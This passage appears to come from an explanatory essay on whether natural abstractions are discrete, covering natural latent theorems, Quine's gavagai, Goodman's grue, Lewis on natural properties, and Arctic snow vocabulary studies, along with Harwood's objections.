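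Another reader thought the programme needed more learning theory. Even if a natural latent exists, a learner might need too much data or computing time to find it. The uniqueness theorem compares natural latents that two minds already have, so it can't show that either of them would learn one.

### When Alice and Bob almost agree

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observations, but real people never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows by counterexample that nearly identical predictions don't always lead to nearly identical latents.

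Alice and Bob are thinking about a communication channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that it works, so the output always equals the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken, so the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2^50, or about one in a quadrillion. For Alice, the message is an approximate natural latent over the input and output, and it contains a million bits. For Bob, the input and output share almost no information, so the natural latent is empty. In both cases the errors are only about a billionth of a bit.

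Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by about 50 bits on a standard measure, which means that 50 bits of evidence could turn one view into the other. But their latents differ by a million bits. We can make the latents as precise as we like by making the message longer and the probabilities smaller. As we do, the difference between the latents grows exponentially faster than the difference between the predictions.

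Commenters disagreed about whether this is a fault in the theory. One argued that Alice and Bob believe very different things about the channel, so they ought to have different concepts of it. Another commenter thought a realistic agent would keep both hypotheses in mind, with a separate latent for each, and then work out which was true. Alice and Bob wouldn't disagree for long if they could test the channel. If Bob saw 60 bits arrive correctly, he would go from being almost sure the channel was broken to giving odds of about 1,000 to 1 that it worked.

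The example counts less against discreteness than against convergence. Alice's concept contains a whole message and Bob's contains nothing, so his isn't a slightly altered version of hers. But the example does show that two minds whose predictions are only a few dozen bits apart can't infer from this that their concepts match.

To repair this, Wentworth suggests in his post that each agent build a latent by imagining fresh values for each observation, given all the others. In the channel example, Alice and Bob would still disagree about which values of this latent were likely, but agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implied about the messages. He later proved a general bound of this kind, but it weakens as the number of observations grows, and he described it as mediocre.

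### Extra randomness and a failed proof

The 2025 paper requires anyone who sees either observation to be nearly certain of the latent. An older, looser definition requires only that, once someone has seen one observation, the other adds almost nothing to what they know about the latent. Under this definition, the text of a newspaper plus the result of an unrelated coin toss is a natural latent over two copies of the newspaper, because neither copy contains any clue about the toss. Alice's latent could be the text plus one coin toss, and Bob's could be the text plus a different toss. They would know the same things about the newspapers, but neither could work out the other's whole latent.

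Wentworth and Lorell call the looser kind "stochastic" and the stricter kind "deterministic". They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of a similar size, which would mean that one can always remove the extra randomness. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and in August they posted their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". One step was invalid, and they couldn't repair it. They posted a new proof on 11 August 2026.

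The uniqueness theorem in the 2025 paper doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the theorem covers only deterministic natural latents. But the conjecture affects how often the theorem applies. If the conjecture were false, stochastic natural latents could be common in some systems without the paper's guarantee applying to any of them.

### How much noise a shared concept can survive

A little noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, from June 2026, gives the example of two people who record the same coin toss. If both records are always right, the result of the toss is an exact natural latent, with an entropy of 1 bit. But if the second person records a fresh toss instead one time in a hundred, every combination of records is possible, and neither person can be certain what the other recorded. There is then no exact natural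 latent, even though the records still share 0.955 bits of information.

A theory of real concepts must therefore allow some error. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, from July 2026, calculates the smallest possible errors for two bell-shaped measurements of the same thing. If the correlation between them is ρ, and the latent has to explain all of it, then someone who has seen one measurement could still learn at least

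½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits

about the latent by seeing the other. At a correlation of 0.9 this comes to 0.46 bits, and as the correlation approaches 1 it rises to half a bit. It then drops to zero if the measurements are identical.

This half-bit is the information gained by doubling the data. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll the same loaded die many times. If Alice could also see Bob's rolls, she would have twice as much data about the bias. That would halve the variance of her estimate, giving her half a bit more information however many rolls she started with. Meanwhile, the information that the two measurements share grows with their correlation, from 1.2 bits at 0.9 to 6.1 bits at 0.9999. Alice and Bob have slightly different estimates of the same quantity, which is the kind of variation that "approximately discrete" allows.

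They can also reduce the error by leaving a little of the correlation unexplained. The best compromise has errors of about 0.18 bits in both mediation and redundancy when the correlation is 0.9, and about 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1.

*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) comes closest to a result about discreteness itself. It considers observers who share several features at once. Any two sets of jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped) measurements can be rewritten as independent pairs of features, each pair with its own correlation. There is only one way to do this, apart from the choice of units, unless two of the correlations are equal, in which case any rotation of those two features works just as well. This matches the gear example, where speed and temperature are about equally reliable across patches of one gear but have very different correlations across two meshed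 gears.

If the observers tolerate a certain amount of unexplained correlation, their best shared concept reduces every strong correlation to the same remaining level, which the post calls a "waterline", and ignores any feature whose correlation is already below it. Because correlations usually weaken with distance, the post predicts that as observers move apart, their shared concepts will lose features one at a time in "discrete phase transitions" rather than blur gradually. It leaves the proofs to later posts and cautions that the real world does not even approximately follow the bell-shaped distributions it assumes.

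But a feature can fade before it disappears. With the waterline at 0.5, the formulas for bell-shaped variables give the following amounts of information about a feature in the shared concept:

| Correlation of the feature between the two observers | Bits in the shared concept |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.49 | 0 |

The number of features drops suddenly, for example from two to one, but by then the lost feature contributes almost nothing. If two warm gears moved slowly apart while a chain kept their speeds matched, their shared concept would contain less and less information about temperature until only speed was left. The best concept would be slightly different at each distance.

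## Does discreteness answer the philosophical doubt that examples can fix a meaning?

The uniqueness theorem for natural latents applies only to people who already make the same predictions, and it guarantees only that their concepts carry the same information. Two mid-twentieth-century philosophical problems fall outside that guarantee. In one, people agree on every example so far but expect different things next. In the other, people will always agree on every example, but their words might still refer to different things.

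### Rabbits and their undetached parts

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist translating an unfamiliar language from scratch. Its speakers assent to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, to rabbit parts that are still attached, or to the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Speakers would use "Gavagai" on the same occasions in each case, because wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage and an attached rabbit part.

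Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part. The linguist could point at a rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Suppose the speaker says yes. An ear isn't a foot, so the answer seems to rule out "undetached rabbit part". But she had to translate "same" to ask the question. If the word she used means "part of the same animal as", the speaker would say yes even if "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part". Quine thought a linguist could always keep a rival translation by adjusting how she translates "same", plurals and other small words.

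A linguist who settles on "rabbit" therefore assumes that the speakers are "enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits" and no such term for rabbit stages or parts. This assumption is a prior, like the biases children bring to new words.

Quine accepted that a linguist could find out which things speakers consider alike. Even an animal's trained responses reveal what it treats as similar. His problem would remain if everyone sorted animals into the same clusters.

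Philosophers have disputed his claim that the choice of translation hardly affects which sentences are true. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, lists Evans and Fodor among those who have offered counterexamples, and notes that others have proposed ways to patch the claim. In one possible counterexample, the linguist sees a brown rabbit with one white foot and asks, "White gavagai?" The speaker says no. If "gavagai" meant an undetached part, he should have said yes, because the foot is white. The linguist could decide that "white" means "belonging to a white animal", but then she would need a different translation when he calls a cloud white.

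### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman posed the other problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, a book from the mid-1950s. The problem uses a future time t, such as the start of 2050. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

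Observing more emeralds before 2050 won't settle whether all emeralds are green or all emeralds are grue. Suppose a learner considers the green hypothesis a thousand times as probable as the grue one. Under both hypotheses, every emerald observed before 2050 is certain to look green, so after a million emeralds the odds are still a thousand to one. The learner's preference for green can't have come from those examples.

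Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on the language one starts with, as Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) explain in *Conceptual spaces*. "Grue" may seem artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". A bleen thing is blue if someone examines it before t and green otherwise, so they would define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before t, and bleen otherwise". Goodman concluded that people make predictions with "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have often used it to make predictions before. This describes the habit but doesn't show that it will succeed after t.

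### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis held that there is a property for every set of possible objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that an object has the property just by belonging to the set. Most of these sets are miscellaneous, so Lewis also held that some properties are more natural than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts "electrically charged" with "electrically charged and not part of a fish", for example, and "green" with "grue".

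In the early 1980s, Lewis began using this distinction to explain what words mean. An interpretation of a language should fit how people use it, but many interpretations may fit equally well. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, he added that some interpretations are more "eligible" because they give words more natural referents. "Green" and "grue" both fit everything people have said about emeralds so far, but eligibility favours "green". It would also favour "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part" if rabbits are the more natural kind.

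Eligibility may not settle which kind a word means when one natural kind contains another, as with dogs and animals. Scholz and Vosgerau describe one possible solution, which is to say that each object belongs to only one natural kind. But that would exclude most of the kinds that scientists use.

A more serious objection is that eligibility doesn't explain how speakers pick out natural properties. An interpreter can use it to work out what a woman means by "green", but it doesn't identify anything in her brain that will lead her to expect a green emerald in 2051. If she were disposed to expect a blue one, the naturalness of green wouldn't change her mind. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors similarly objected that theories in which words refer directly to kinds in the world don't explain how people grasp those meanings. Lewis dismissed any "psychologistic theory of naturalness", in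 which properties count as natural because human minds happen to represent them.

Wentworth's hypothesis could supply the missing explanation, though this comparison is the author's own. If natural properties are useful for prediction, minds with limited memory may track them through ordinary learning and then attach words to them. However, Lewis and Wentworth mean different things by "natural". The encyclopedia groups "being a cappuccino" with "grue", yet people easily share the concept of a cappuccino.

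### Convex regions

Gärdenfors bases naturalness on how people perceive similarity. In his theory, concepts are regions of a space in which similar things are close together. Researchers can construct such a space from people's similarity judgements. The dimensions of the colour space, for example, are hue, saturation and brightness. Gärdenfors proposed that a natural property must occupy a convex region of its space, which is a region that includes everything between any two points in it.

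To show that this excludes grue, he adds a dimension for time. On a standard colour wheel, pure green has a hue of 120 degrees and pure blue 240. Suppose "green" covers hues from 90 to 150 degrees, and consider two grue objects:

- A green one with a hue of 120 degrees, which someone first examines one year before t.
- A blue one with a hue of 240 degrees, which someone first examines nine years after t.

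An object a fifth of the way from the first to the second has a hue of 144 degrees and is first examined one year after t. It is green, so it isn't grue. The region for grue therefore isn't convex, whereas green passes the test because it covers the same range of hues at all times.

But someone could draw the space differently, with an axis on which green things before t lie next to blue things after t. Grue would then be convex and green would not. Gärdenfors recognized this danger and answered that people can't choose their similarity spaces at will, because evolution and experience have adapted them to the world. Scholz and Vosgerau reply that evolution selects for survival rather than accuracy, and that even our colour concepts correspond poorly to the physical spectrum of light. They argue that convexity reduces the number of candidate concepts without ensuring that the rest match the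 world. The concept of an orc, for instance, would probably be convex. Evolution also can't have selected against grue, because until t an animal that expected grue emeralds would do exactly as well as one that expected green ones.

Quine himself later proposed that people have an innate sense of similarity. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, describe how this would help someone learn the word "yellow" from a banana. She wouldn't consider "this banana and that blue car" as a meaning, because the two are too far apart in her similarity space. But they argue that a learner who could form only convex regions of perceptual space could learn only simple perceptual regularities. That would make it hard to explain how anyone learns abstract concepts.

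Convexity doesn't require concepts to be discrete. Hues from 90 to 150 degrees form a convex region, but so do hues from 90 to 150.001 degrees. Gärdenfors can therefore exclude grue and still allow a continuum of slightly different concepts of green.

### Is grue a natural abstraction?

The following tests of discreteness, on grue and then "gavagai", are also the author's own. Discreteness alone can't exclude grue. Grue and bleen are as far apart as green and blue, so a set of abstractions with grue and bleen instead of green and blue would be just as discrete.

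Discreteness implies that most versions of grue aren't natural abstractions. There is a version for every possible time t, and versions whose times are a minute apart differ only for things first examined during that minute. Since t can vary continuously, the versions form a continuum, so they can't all belong to a discrete set, though one of them still could.

To exclude that one too, we need an argument that grue isn't natural. Redundancy seems to provide one. Suppose a jeweller has a chip from a gemstone but doesn't know when anyone first examined the stone. She can see whether it is green or blue, and any other chip would have shown her the same. She can't tell whether it is grue or bleen, because that also depends on when the stone was first examined, which has left no mark on the chip. So colour is redundant across the chips but grueness isn't. The argument doesn't depend on which word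 is simpler, since a jeweller who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have the same difficulty.

A small change to the definition avoids this argument. Let "grue" mean green at any moment before t and blue at any moment after it, whether or not anyone has examined the object. A jeweller who knows the date can then tell from any chip whether the stone is grue. For anyone who knows the date, learning whether a stone is grue or bleen gives exactly the same information as learning whether it is green or blue. Wentworth's preference for variables that describe one place doesn't rule out this definition either, because it combines a chip's colour only with the date, not with anything happening elsewhere.

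The new definition does no harm if it only relabels things. Someone could write in a diary that every emerald changes from grue to bleen at the start of 2050, and still expect emeralds to stay green, as the rest of us do. The harmful case is a person who expects emeralds to look blue in 2051. The uniqueness theorem can't rule this out, because it assumes that people's predictions already match.

A learner could rule out this person's prediction by preferring laws that work the same way at all times. Traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, and as far as anyone knows, the date makes no difference. But all our evidence about these elements also comes from before t, so a grue-like version of chemistry could fit it equally well. A learner could instead penalize long descriptions. Specifying one day in the next century takes about 15 bits, which counts against grue if the learner's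 basic words are green and blue, but against green if they are grue and bleen. Either way, the learner needs a prior that treats green and grue differently, and wide gaps between concepts don't provide one.

### The same information about different objects

Discreteness is more useful against some of the other things "gavagai" could mean. If the word meant "rabbit's tail", it wouldn't apply to a rabbit that had lost its tail, so a few well-chosen examples could distinguish the two meanings. But no example can separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part". Suppose Alice tracks whether a rabbit is present and Bob tracks whether an undetached rabbit part is present. Each can work out the other's answer with certainty:

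H(Alice's answer | Bob's answer) = H(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) = 0

Both answers therefore satisfy mediation and redundancy equally well. Natural latents are fixed only up to the information they carry, so the theory treats the two answers as the same latent.

Quine's example of a coin shows how unusual this is. An old American five-cent coin had a Native American's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, so people called it both an "Indian nickel" and a "buffalo nickel". A novice who found a coin with the same head but a different reverse might decide that there were two kinds of Indian nickel, while an expert would call the coin a fake. For the novice, the two names carry slightly different information because a coin could turn out to be an Indian nickel but not a buffalo nickel, whereas no rabbit, however surprising, could turn up without undetached rabbit parts.

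We still have reasons to expect minds to keep track of whole, lasting rabbits. Suppose Alice has seen the same rabbit 100 times, and its markings take 10 bits to describe. If she has one variable for the rabbit, she can store the markings once. If she treats each stage as a separate object, she must either store them 100 times, using 1,000 bits, or link the stages through a shared variable, which would amount to a variable for the rabbit. Whole rabbits also resemble one another far more closely than rabbit parts such as a whisker and a liver do.

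These considerations support the linguist's assumption that people are likely to have a short word for rabbits. But Alice could keep a variable for each rabbit and still use "gavagai" for its stages or parts. She would say the word on the same occasions, and her model of the world would need no extra information.

### Whether the difference matters for communication

If Alice shouts "Gavagai!" because a rabbit is eating the lettuces, Bob will run to the vegetable patch whether he thinks the word means a rabbit or a part of one. Quine said that whole sentences can match even if their words don't correspond. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about how to interpret Lewis, sees little point in using naturalness to choose between accounts that give every sentence the same truth conditions. He asks why the meanings of sentence parts should be objectively natural, rather than simple for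 linguists to work with. On this view, two people who share all the information need nothing else to communicate.

The opposing view is that differences in meaning can show up when people reuse words in new sentences. Someone who learned "gavagai" from remarks about whether a rabbit was there may later use it to count, describe or trade. Suppose Alice offers Bob a blanket for two gavagais. If Bob thinks the word means an undetached rabbit part, he could bring her a single rabbit and point out that it has two ears. If Evans and Fodor are right that the rival translations make different sentences true, people who meant different things by the word would eventually misunderstand each other.

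For communication, the second view is right only if the difference affects some sentence that people might use. In that case, they can learn from the misunderstanding, because Alice's complaint about the missing rabbit would be a new example with information that the earlier ones lacked. If Bob also understands "two" and every other word in a way that makes up for the difference, he will bring two rabbits, and the difference will never cause a misunderstanding. The only open question would then be whether his word refers to rabbits or to their parts, and Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter.

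## How can two people share a concept and still differ in detail?

If one speaker uses "gavagai" for rabbits and another for their undetached parts, and both adjust their other words to match, neither will ever notice the difference. People do notice many other differences between their concepts. One person calls the grey mush beside a road "snow", while another calls it "slush". A skier has several words for what a commuter calls "snow". Wentworth's claim allows all of this. In the 2021 exchange, he ruled out that two people could have intuitive concepts of snow that are arbitrarily close yet different.

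### Differences the claim allows

One person may lack the concept. Wentworth's example is a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator, which would probably never encounter snow and so would never use a concept of it.

People can also define a word differently but use it the same way. Asked what snow is, one person might say "frozen rain" and another "white flakes that fall when it's cold". Taken literally, the first definition covers hail, and the second covers ash falling from a bonfire on a cold day. Neither person would call hail or ash snow, because they don't consult their definitions when they use the word. Definitions can also differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If one ski resort advertises "fresh snow" after a fall of 1 centimetre and another after 1.1 centimetres, their managers can still have the same concept of snow.

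One person may know more than another about the same thing. People who saw cells in wood under a microscope added a fact to their concept of a tree. Wentworth's explanation is that we can refer to a summary without knowing what it contains. For example, trees of the same species share far more DNA than anyone could memorize, but someone who can't recite any of it can still talk about "the DNA that oaks have in common" and work out how to estimate it or what it would help to predict.

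It isn't always clear whether people have learned a new fact or changed their concept. After learning that whales breathe air and suckle their young, many people stopped calling them fish. But even if their concept of fish changed, it excluded a whole group of animals at once, as one would expect if concepts are discrete.

Borderline cases are harder to reconcile with the claim, because a boundary can move by any amount. However, two people with identical concepts can still draw the boundary in different places. Suppose that on some scale of wetness, patches of snow average 2 and patches of slush average 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. Alice and Bob both know this, and each calls a patch whatever it is more likely to be. Alice lives where snow and slush are equally common, so her boundary is at 4. Bob lives where nine patches in ten are snow, so he needs stronger evidence before he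 calls something slush. His boundary is at

4 + (ln 9) / 4 ≈ 4.55

If Bob visited Alice and kept to his usual boundary, they would disagree about roughly 3% of the patches they saw. They would still agree about what snow and slush are typically like.

A single word can also cover several concepts, as "wing" does for birds and aeroplanes. UPF's *Why do both birds and planes have wings* (2026), a university press release, describes a study of how people reuse words in 1,995 languages, which found that they tend to create new words when reusing old ones causes confusion. If Alice has one word where Bob has two, she may have a single broad concept, or have both of Bob's concepts and rely on context to show which she means.

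The claim rules out a gradual drift, from one person to the next, in what people consider typical. Suppose Alice's typical snow had a wetness of 2, Bob's 2.5 and Carol's 3, with somebody at every point in between, all the way up to slush. Then knowing about snow and slush wouldn't be enough to tell which concept a speaker had. If Bob's typical snow had a wetness of 2.05 instead, his difference from Alice would be harmless because it is small compared with the gap between snow and slush.

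### How many Arctic words are there for snow?

To illustrate how some people divide a concept more finely than others, Wentworth mentioned Arctic peoples with 17 notions of snow. He gave no source for the number, and people have exaggerated this story for decades.

The claim that Inuit languages have many words for snow began with the anthropologist Franz Boas, who in 1911 listed four: *aput* for snow on the ground, *qana* for falling snow, *piqsirpoq* for drifting snow and *qimuqsuq* for a snowdrift. In *Inuit Snow Terms*, Kaplan (2003) explains that Boas used them to show how differently languages group ideas. English has unrelated words for lakes, rivers, rain and dew, but another language might derive them all from one word for water.

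In 1940, Benjamin Lee Whorf implied that Eskimo languages had at least five words for snow. According to Scientific American's *Linguists Find Proof of Sweeping Language Pattern Once Deemed a ‘Hoax’*, textbooks and newspapers repeated the claim without checking dictionaries, and in 1984 a *New York Times* editorial cited "100 synonyms". In 1991, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum called the claim "the great Eskimo vocabulary hoax". "Eskimo" is an older name, which many people now avoid, for speakers of the Inuit and Yupik languages.

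Pullum was right that writers had made up numbers, but he went too far in denying that these languages have many words for snow. The count depends partly on what qualifies as a word, because speakers build long words by adding endings, much as English speakers build phrases. The linguist Woodbury notes that a single noun can have about 280 inflected forms, so he counted dictionary entries instead and estimated that Central Alaskan Yupik has between one and two dozen words for snow.

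A stricter count includes only basic roots for snow itself, not for related things such as drifts and storms. Kaplan finds three of these in nearly all the Inuit and Yupik languages, compared with one in English. A looser count gives much higher numbers. The Peninsula, a newspaper in Qatar, reports that the anthropologist Igor Krupnik and others found at least 53 snow terms in the Inuit dialect of Nunavik, in northern Quebec. One of them, *matsaaruti*, means wet snow that can be used to ice a sleigh's runners.

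People who speak the same language can also differ in how finely they divide a concept. Kaplan reports that any speaker of Inupiaq, an Inuit language of Alaska, knows the three basic snow words, but mostly elders and hunters know specialized terms such as *piqaluyak*, glacial ice from a river.

### One word for ice and snow

*Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment* (Regier, Carstensen and Kemp, 2016) tested another of Whorf's suggestions to find out whether climate affects vocabulary more generally. Whorf had noted that Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, uses one word for both ice and snow. If people in warm places rarely need to distinguish the two, other languages spoken there should also use one word for both.

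The researchers looked up "ice" and "snow" in reference works for 50 languages from many families, and in online word lists for a larger set of other languages. They left out languages with no word for one or both, since it would be no surprise if these were spoken in warm places.

| | Library survey | Online word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Languages with one word for both | 13 | 21 |
| Languages with separate words | 37 | 145 |
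| Estimated chance of one word at 8.7°C, the figure for English | 9% | 3% |
| Estimated chance of one word at 21.8°C, the figure for Nahuatl | 31% | 26% |

Languages with one word occurred only in warm regions, while those with separate words occurred in both warm and cold regions. Some of the warm-region languages seem to have borrowed a word from a colonial language. The estimates account for similarities among related languages.

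To test whether languages in warm places have broader categories in general, Regier and colleagues repeated the analysis for about 900 other pairs of meanings that at least ten languages express with one word. Only two pairs had a statistically stronger link with warmth: "man" and "male animal", and "air" and "wind".

They also found that people in colder places mentioned ice and snow more often on Twitter, both across 18 languages and across 25 urban areas in the United States. Pullum had suggested that people surrounded by snow might instead take it for granted, pointing out that beach bums have only one word for sand.

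This is good evidence that people's needs affect how finely their vocabulary divides a subject. It is weaker evidence about their concepts, since a Nahuatl speaker who uses one word for both ice and snow may still think of them as different things. It also can't show that the concepts are discrete, because the researchers recorded only whether a language had one word or two, and so would have missed a language that divided frozen water in an unusual place.

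### Dictionaries of 616 languages

The best-known recent evidence on the Arctic story comes from Khishigsuren and colleagues (2025), in *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages*. "Lexical elaboration" means having many words related to a subject. They collected 1,574 bilingual dictionaries between English and other languages, and measured what share of each dictionary's text mentioned a concept such as "snow" or "horse". Their scores supported 147 of 163 earlier writers' claims about particular languages.

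Among the 616 languages, Eastern Canadian Inuktitut had the highest score for snow. *Do Inuit languages really have many words for snow?*, an article for general readers by Kemp, Vylomova and colleagues (2025), reports that the other two Inuit languages in the data also scored highly. So did Japanese and Scots, which has *feughter* for a sudden, slight fall of snow.

The results for rain show that people's need to talk about something can differ from their exposure to it. Several languages of southern Africa scored highly for rain, though the region gets only a moderate amount. Kemp and colleagues suggest that people there talk about rain even when there is none, because they depend on rain to survive. East Taa, for example, has a respectful form of address for thunder, used to bring rain.

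A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a language has many concepts of snow. Many of the dictionaries were in copyright, so the researchers could see only how often each English word appeared. They couldn't separate names for kinds of snow from related words or example sentences. One Inuktitut word they mention, *kikalukpok*, means "noisy walking on hard snow", which is an activity rather than a kind of snow. Older dictionaries may also reflect the interests of the missionaries and traders who wrote them.

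People can have a concept without having a single word for it. The Marshallese word *jatbo* means "smell of damp clothing", and English speakers know that smell too. The linguist Lynne Murphy told Scientific American that people should be able to talk about anything in any language. A single word is more efficient than a phrase, so people tend to have one for things they often discuss.

### Why finer concepts can still be distinct

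Suppose fresh snow has an average density of 100 kilograms per cubic metre and packed snow 400, both with a standard deviation of 30. Alice calls both "snow", while Bob has a word for each. The two kinds are ten standard deviations apart, so anyone who separates them will agree with Bob about practically every patch. Bob's two concepts are no vaguer than Alice's one. If both kinds are equally common, he conveys one more bit of information than she does each time he names a patch.

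Alice's concept covers both of Bob's, so it is not a slightly altered version of either. She and Bob differ by a whole category, and no gradual series of concepts connects theirs. The same is true with more kinds of snow. If we treat Boas's four words as naming four separate kinds, people could group them into categories in only 15 ways, from one category for everything to one for each kind, including groupings that cut across each other.

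People can agree on finer concepts only while there are gaps to divide along. Suppose Carol divides fresh snow into "light" and "heavy" at a density of 100, and Dave divides it at 103. There is no gap at either point, because fresh snow forms a single cluster with its peak at 100. They would disagree about 4% of patches, and someone else could put the line at 101 or 100.5. At this level of detail, the possible concepts form a continuum. Real snow may have some divisions with gaps and some without. Falling snow is clearly distinct from snow on the ground, but snow on the ground packs down gradually. Wentworth said that finer concepts would still be unambiguous, which is plausible for falling snow versus snow on the ground but doubtful for degrees of packing.

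### Choosing the wrong level

Even when every level is distinct, a listener can choose the wrong one. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Inuktitut Words for Snow and Ice* gives the example of *maujaq*, which people in Nunavik use for snow that one sinks into. The word applies to any soft ground, including mud and quicksand, but in winter it can only mean snow. Similarly, *illusaq* means any material for building a house, but when people are building an igloo, it means firm, workable snow.

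A visitor who spent one winter in Nunavik could conclude that *maujaq* was a word for soft snow. Nobody would correct her, because she and her neighbours would agree about every example. In spring, someone might warn her about *maujaq* on a path with no snow on it, and she would realize her mistake. One example could be enough, because the difference between "soft snow" and "soft ground" is large and obvious. If there were a continuum of concepts between them, she might need many more examples to learn what the word covered.

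Children may tend to guess word meanings too narrowly. *Rethinking the Origins of Cross‐Language Effects* (2026) reports that Japanese- and English-speaking children interpret action verbs as referring to similar narrow categories, even when the verbs are general. A child and an adult can therefore use the same verb successfully for some time while the child's meaning covers much less than the adult's.

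### Different surroundings and needs

Two minds may also have reason to form different concepts, not just the same concept at different levels of detail, because what is worth knowing depends on what else is around. Wentworth imagined that the Earth had been destroyed and only one tree was left. Most of the tree's DNA sequence would then predict nothing about anything far away, so it would not be a natural abstraction. In a world full of related trees, the same sequence carries information about all of them.

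Other people are part of the surroundings too. Wentworth agreed with a commenter that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential agents use it. For example, anyone who sells alcohol or runs an election has to keep track of the legal age of adulthood, even though the legislature could have chosen a slightly different age.

Needs matter most for concepts that are partly about what people want. A weed is roughly a plant that a gardener doesn't want, and two gardeners who agree about every other plant may disagree about clover. If the garden has many species, their concepts of a weed could be very close but still different. Someone who thinks natural abstractions are discrete would probably say that "weed" is not a natural abstraction, or that the gardeners share the concept "unwanted plant" and just want different things.

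### Harwood's two cameras

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood (2024) argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are alike. He imagines two systems with the same goals exploring the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The first might form a concept of blue, and the second might not.

Different colours can look identical to the second system. One common way of converting colour to grey turns both the brightest pure blue a screen can show and a dark green into the same very dark grey, at 29 on a scale from 0 to 255. The system can't tell two such patches apart, however long it observes them.

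Harwood expects defenders of the hypothesis to reply that the comparison is unfair because the two systems must have similar senses. He says they could give the same kind of reply when systems differ in surroundings, mental capacity or goals. For example, someone who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one, and a tarantula wouldn't understand what Bulgaria is even after lectures on Bulgarian history. If defenders excuse all these cases, he argues, the hypothesis comes close to saying that identical minds will share abstractions, which is trivial.

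Wentworth replied that minds do need similar surroundings, but not similar senses. The more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be before they converge. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. By the same reasoning, a capable system with a black-and-white camera could put a blue filter over the lens. The blue patch would stay visible while the green one went almost black, so the system would discover that they differ in colour.

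Another commenter pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak and could use the same concepts as other people. Her case shows that someone with very different senses can acquire those concepts. But Keller learned from people who already had them, so it doesn't show that she would have formed them on her own.

### The pixel game

Harwood's example about goals is a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. System A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores for white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the middle square. If both have to use short programs, Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle".

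These concepts are about as different as they could be. The top half contains 10 of the 20 rim pixels and 8 of the 16 middle ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help you guess whether it is on the rim. The game is therefore a problem for convergence, but it isn't an example of two people sharing a concept and differing in detail.

A small change to the game also makes it a problem for discreteness. Suppose system C has the same goal as A, except that the top left pixel should be white. C would need the concept "top half except for one corner". There are 2^36, or about 69 billion, ways to choose which pixels should be black, and each differs from 36 others by a single pixel. On a 600 by 600 grid, a single pixel would be only one part in 360,000. If concepts simply followed goals, they could be arbitrarily close together on a large enough grid.

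One commenter answered that none of these groupings is natural in the game itself, because they come from the players' goals. The pixels start in a random arrangement, so nothing on the board connects those in the top half. In the real world, the parts of a tree stay together and resemble each other regardless of what anyone wants. The commenter added that if A and B played on the same board, "rim" and "middle" would also become useful to A, because A would need them to predict what B would do.

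Wentworth answered that capable minds need the natural abstractions whatever their goals are. A mind can avoid them by simulating everything in detail, which takes an enormous amount of computation, or by using concepts that don't fit the world, which leads to mistakes. He thinks a mind has to use natural abstractions to reason both correctly and with little computation. Less capable minds may use only some of them, but he doesn't expect even these minds to use "a continuum of abstractions".

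### What would count against the claim?

Harwood found the discussion confusing. Whenever he pointed out systems that don't share abstractions, people who believed in the hypothesis agreed with him but didn't treat this as evidence against it. Wentworth did say that one of the standard ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to show that minds with different goals and constraints fail to converge. But he added that the minds must have fairly general capabilities, which gives defenders another possible excuse when a mind fails to converge.

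Natural abstractions could be discrete even if Alice and Bob disagree about whether something is snow. It might be a borderline case, or one of them might divide snow more finely, know less about it or use the word in another sense. No single disagreement can therefore refute the claim that natural abstractions are discrete, but researchers can test each explanation. If the disagreement is about a borderline case, Alice and Bob should agree about typical ones. If one of them knows less, learning the missing facts should help. If they use the word in different senses, a clearer context should bring them into agreement.

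Researchers could also change a capable system's goals in small steps and see how its concepts change. Alex Altair, who had discussed the hypothesis with Harwood, suggested that small changes in goals should produce only small changes in abstractions. If abstractions are discrete, most small changes in goals should have almost no effect, and a few should make the system gain or drop a whole concept. If each small change shifted a concept slightly, that would be evidence against discreteness, even though it would fit Altair's suggestion.

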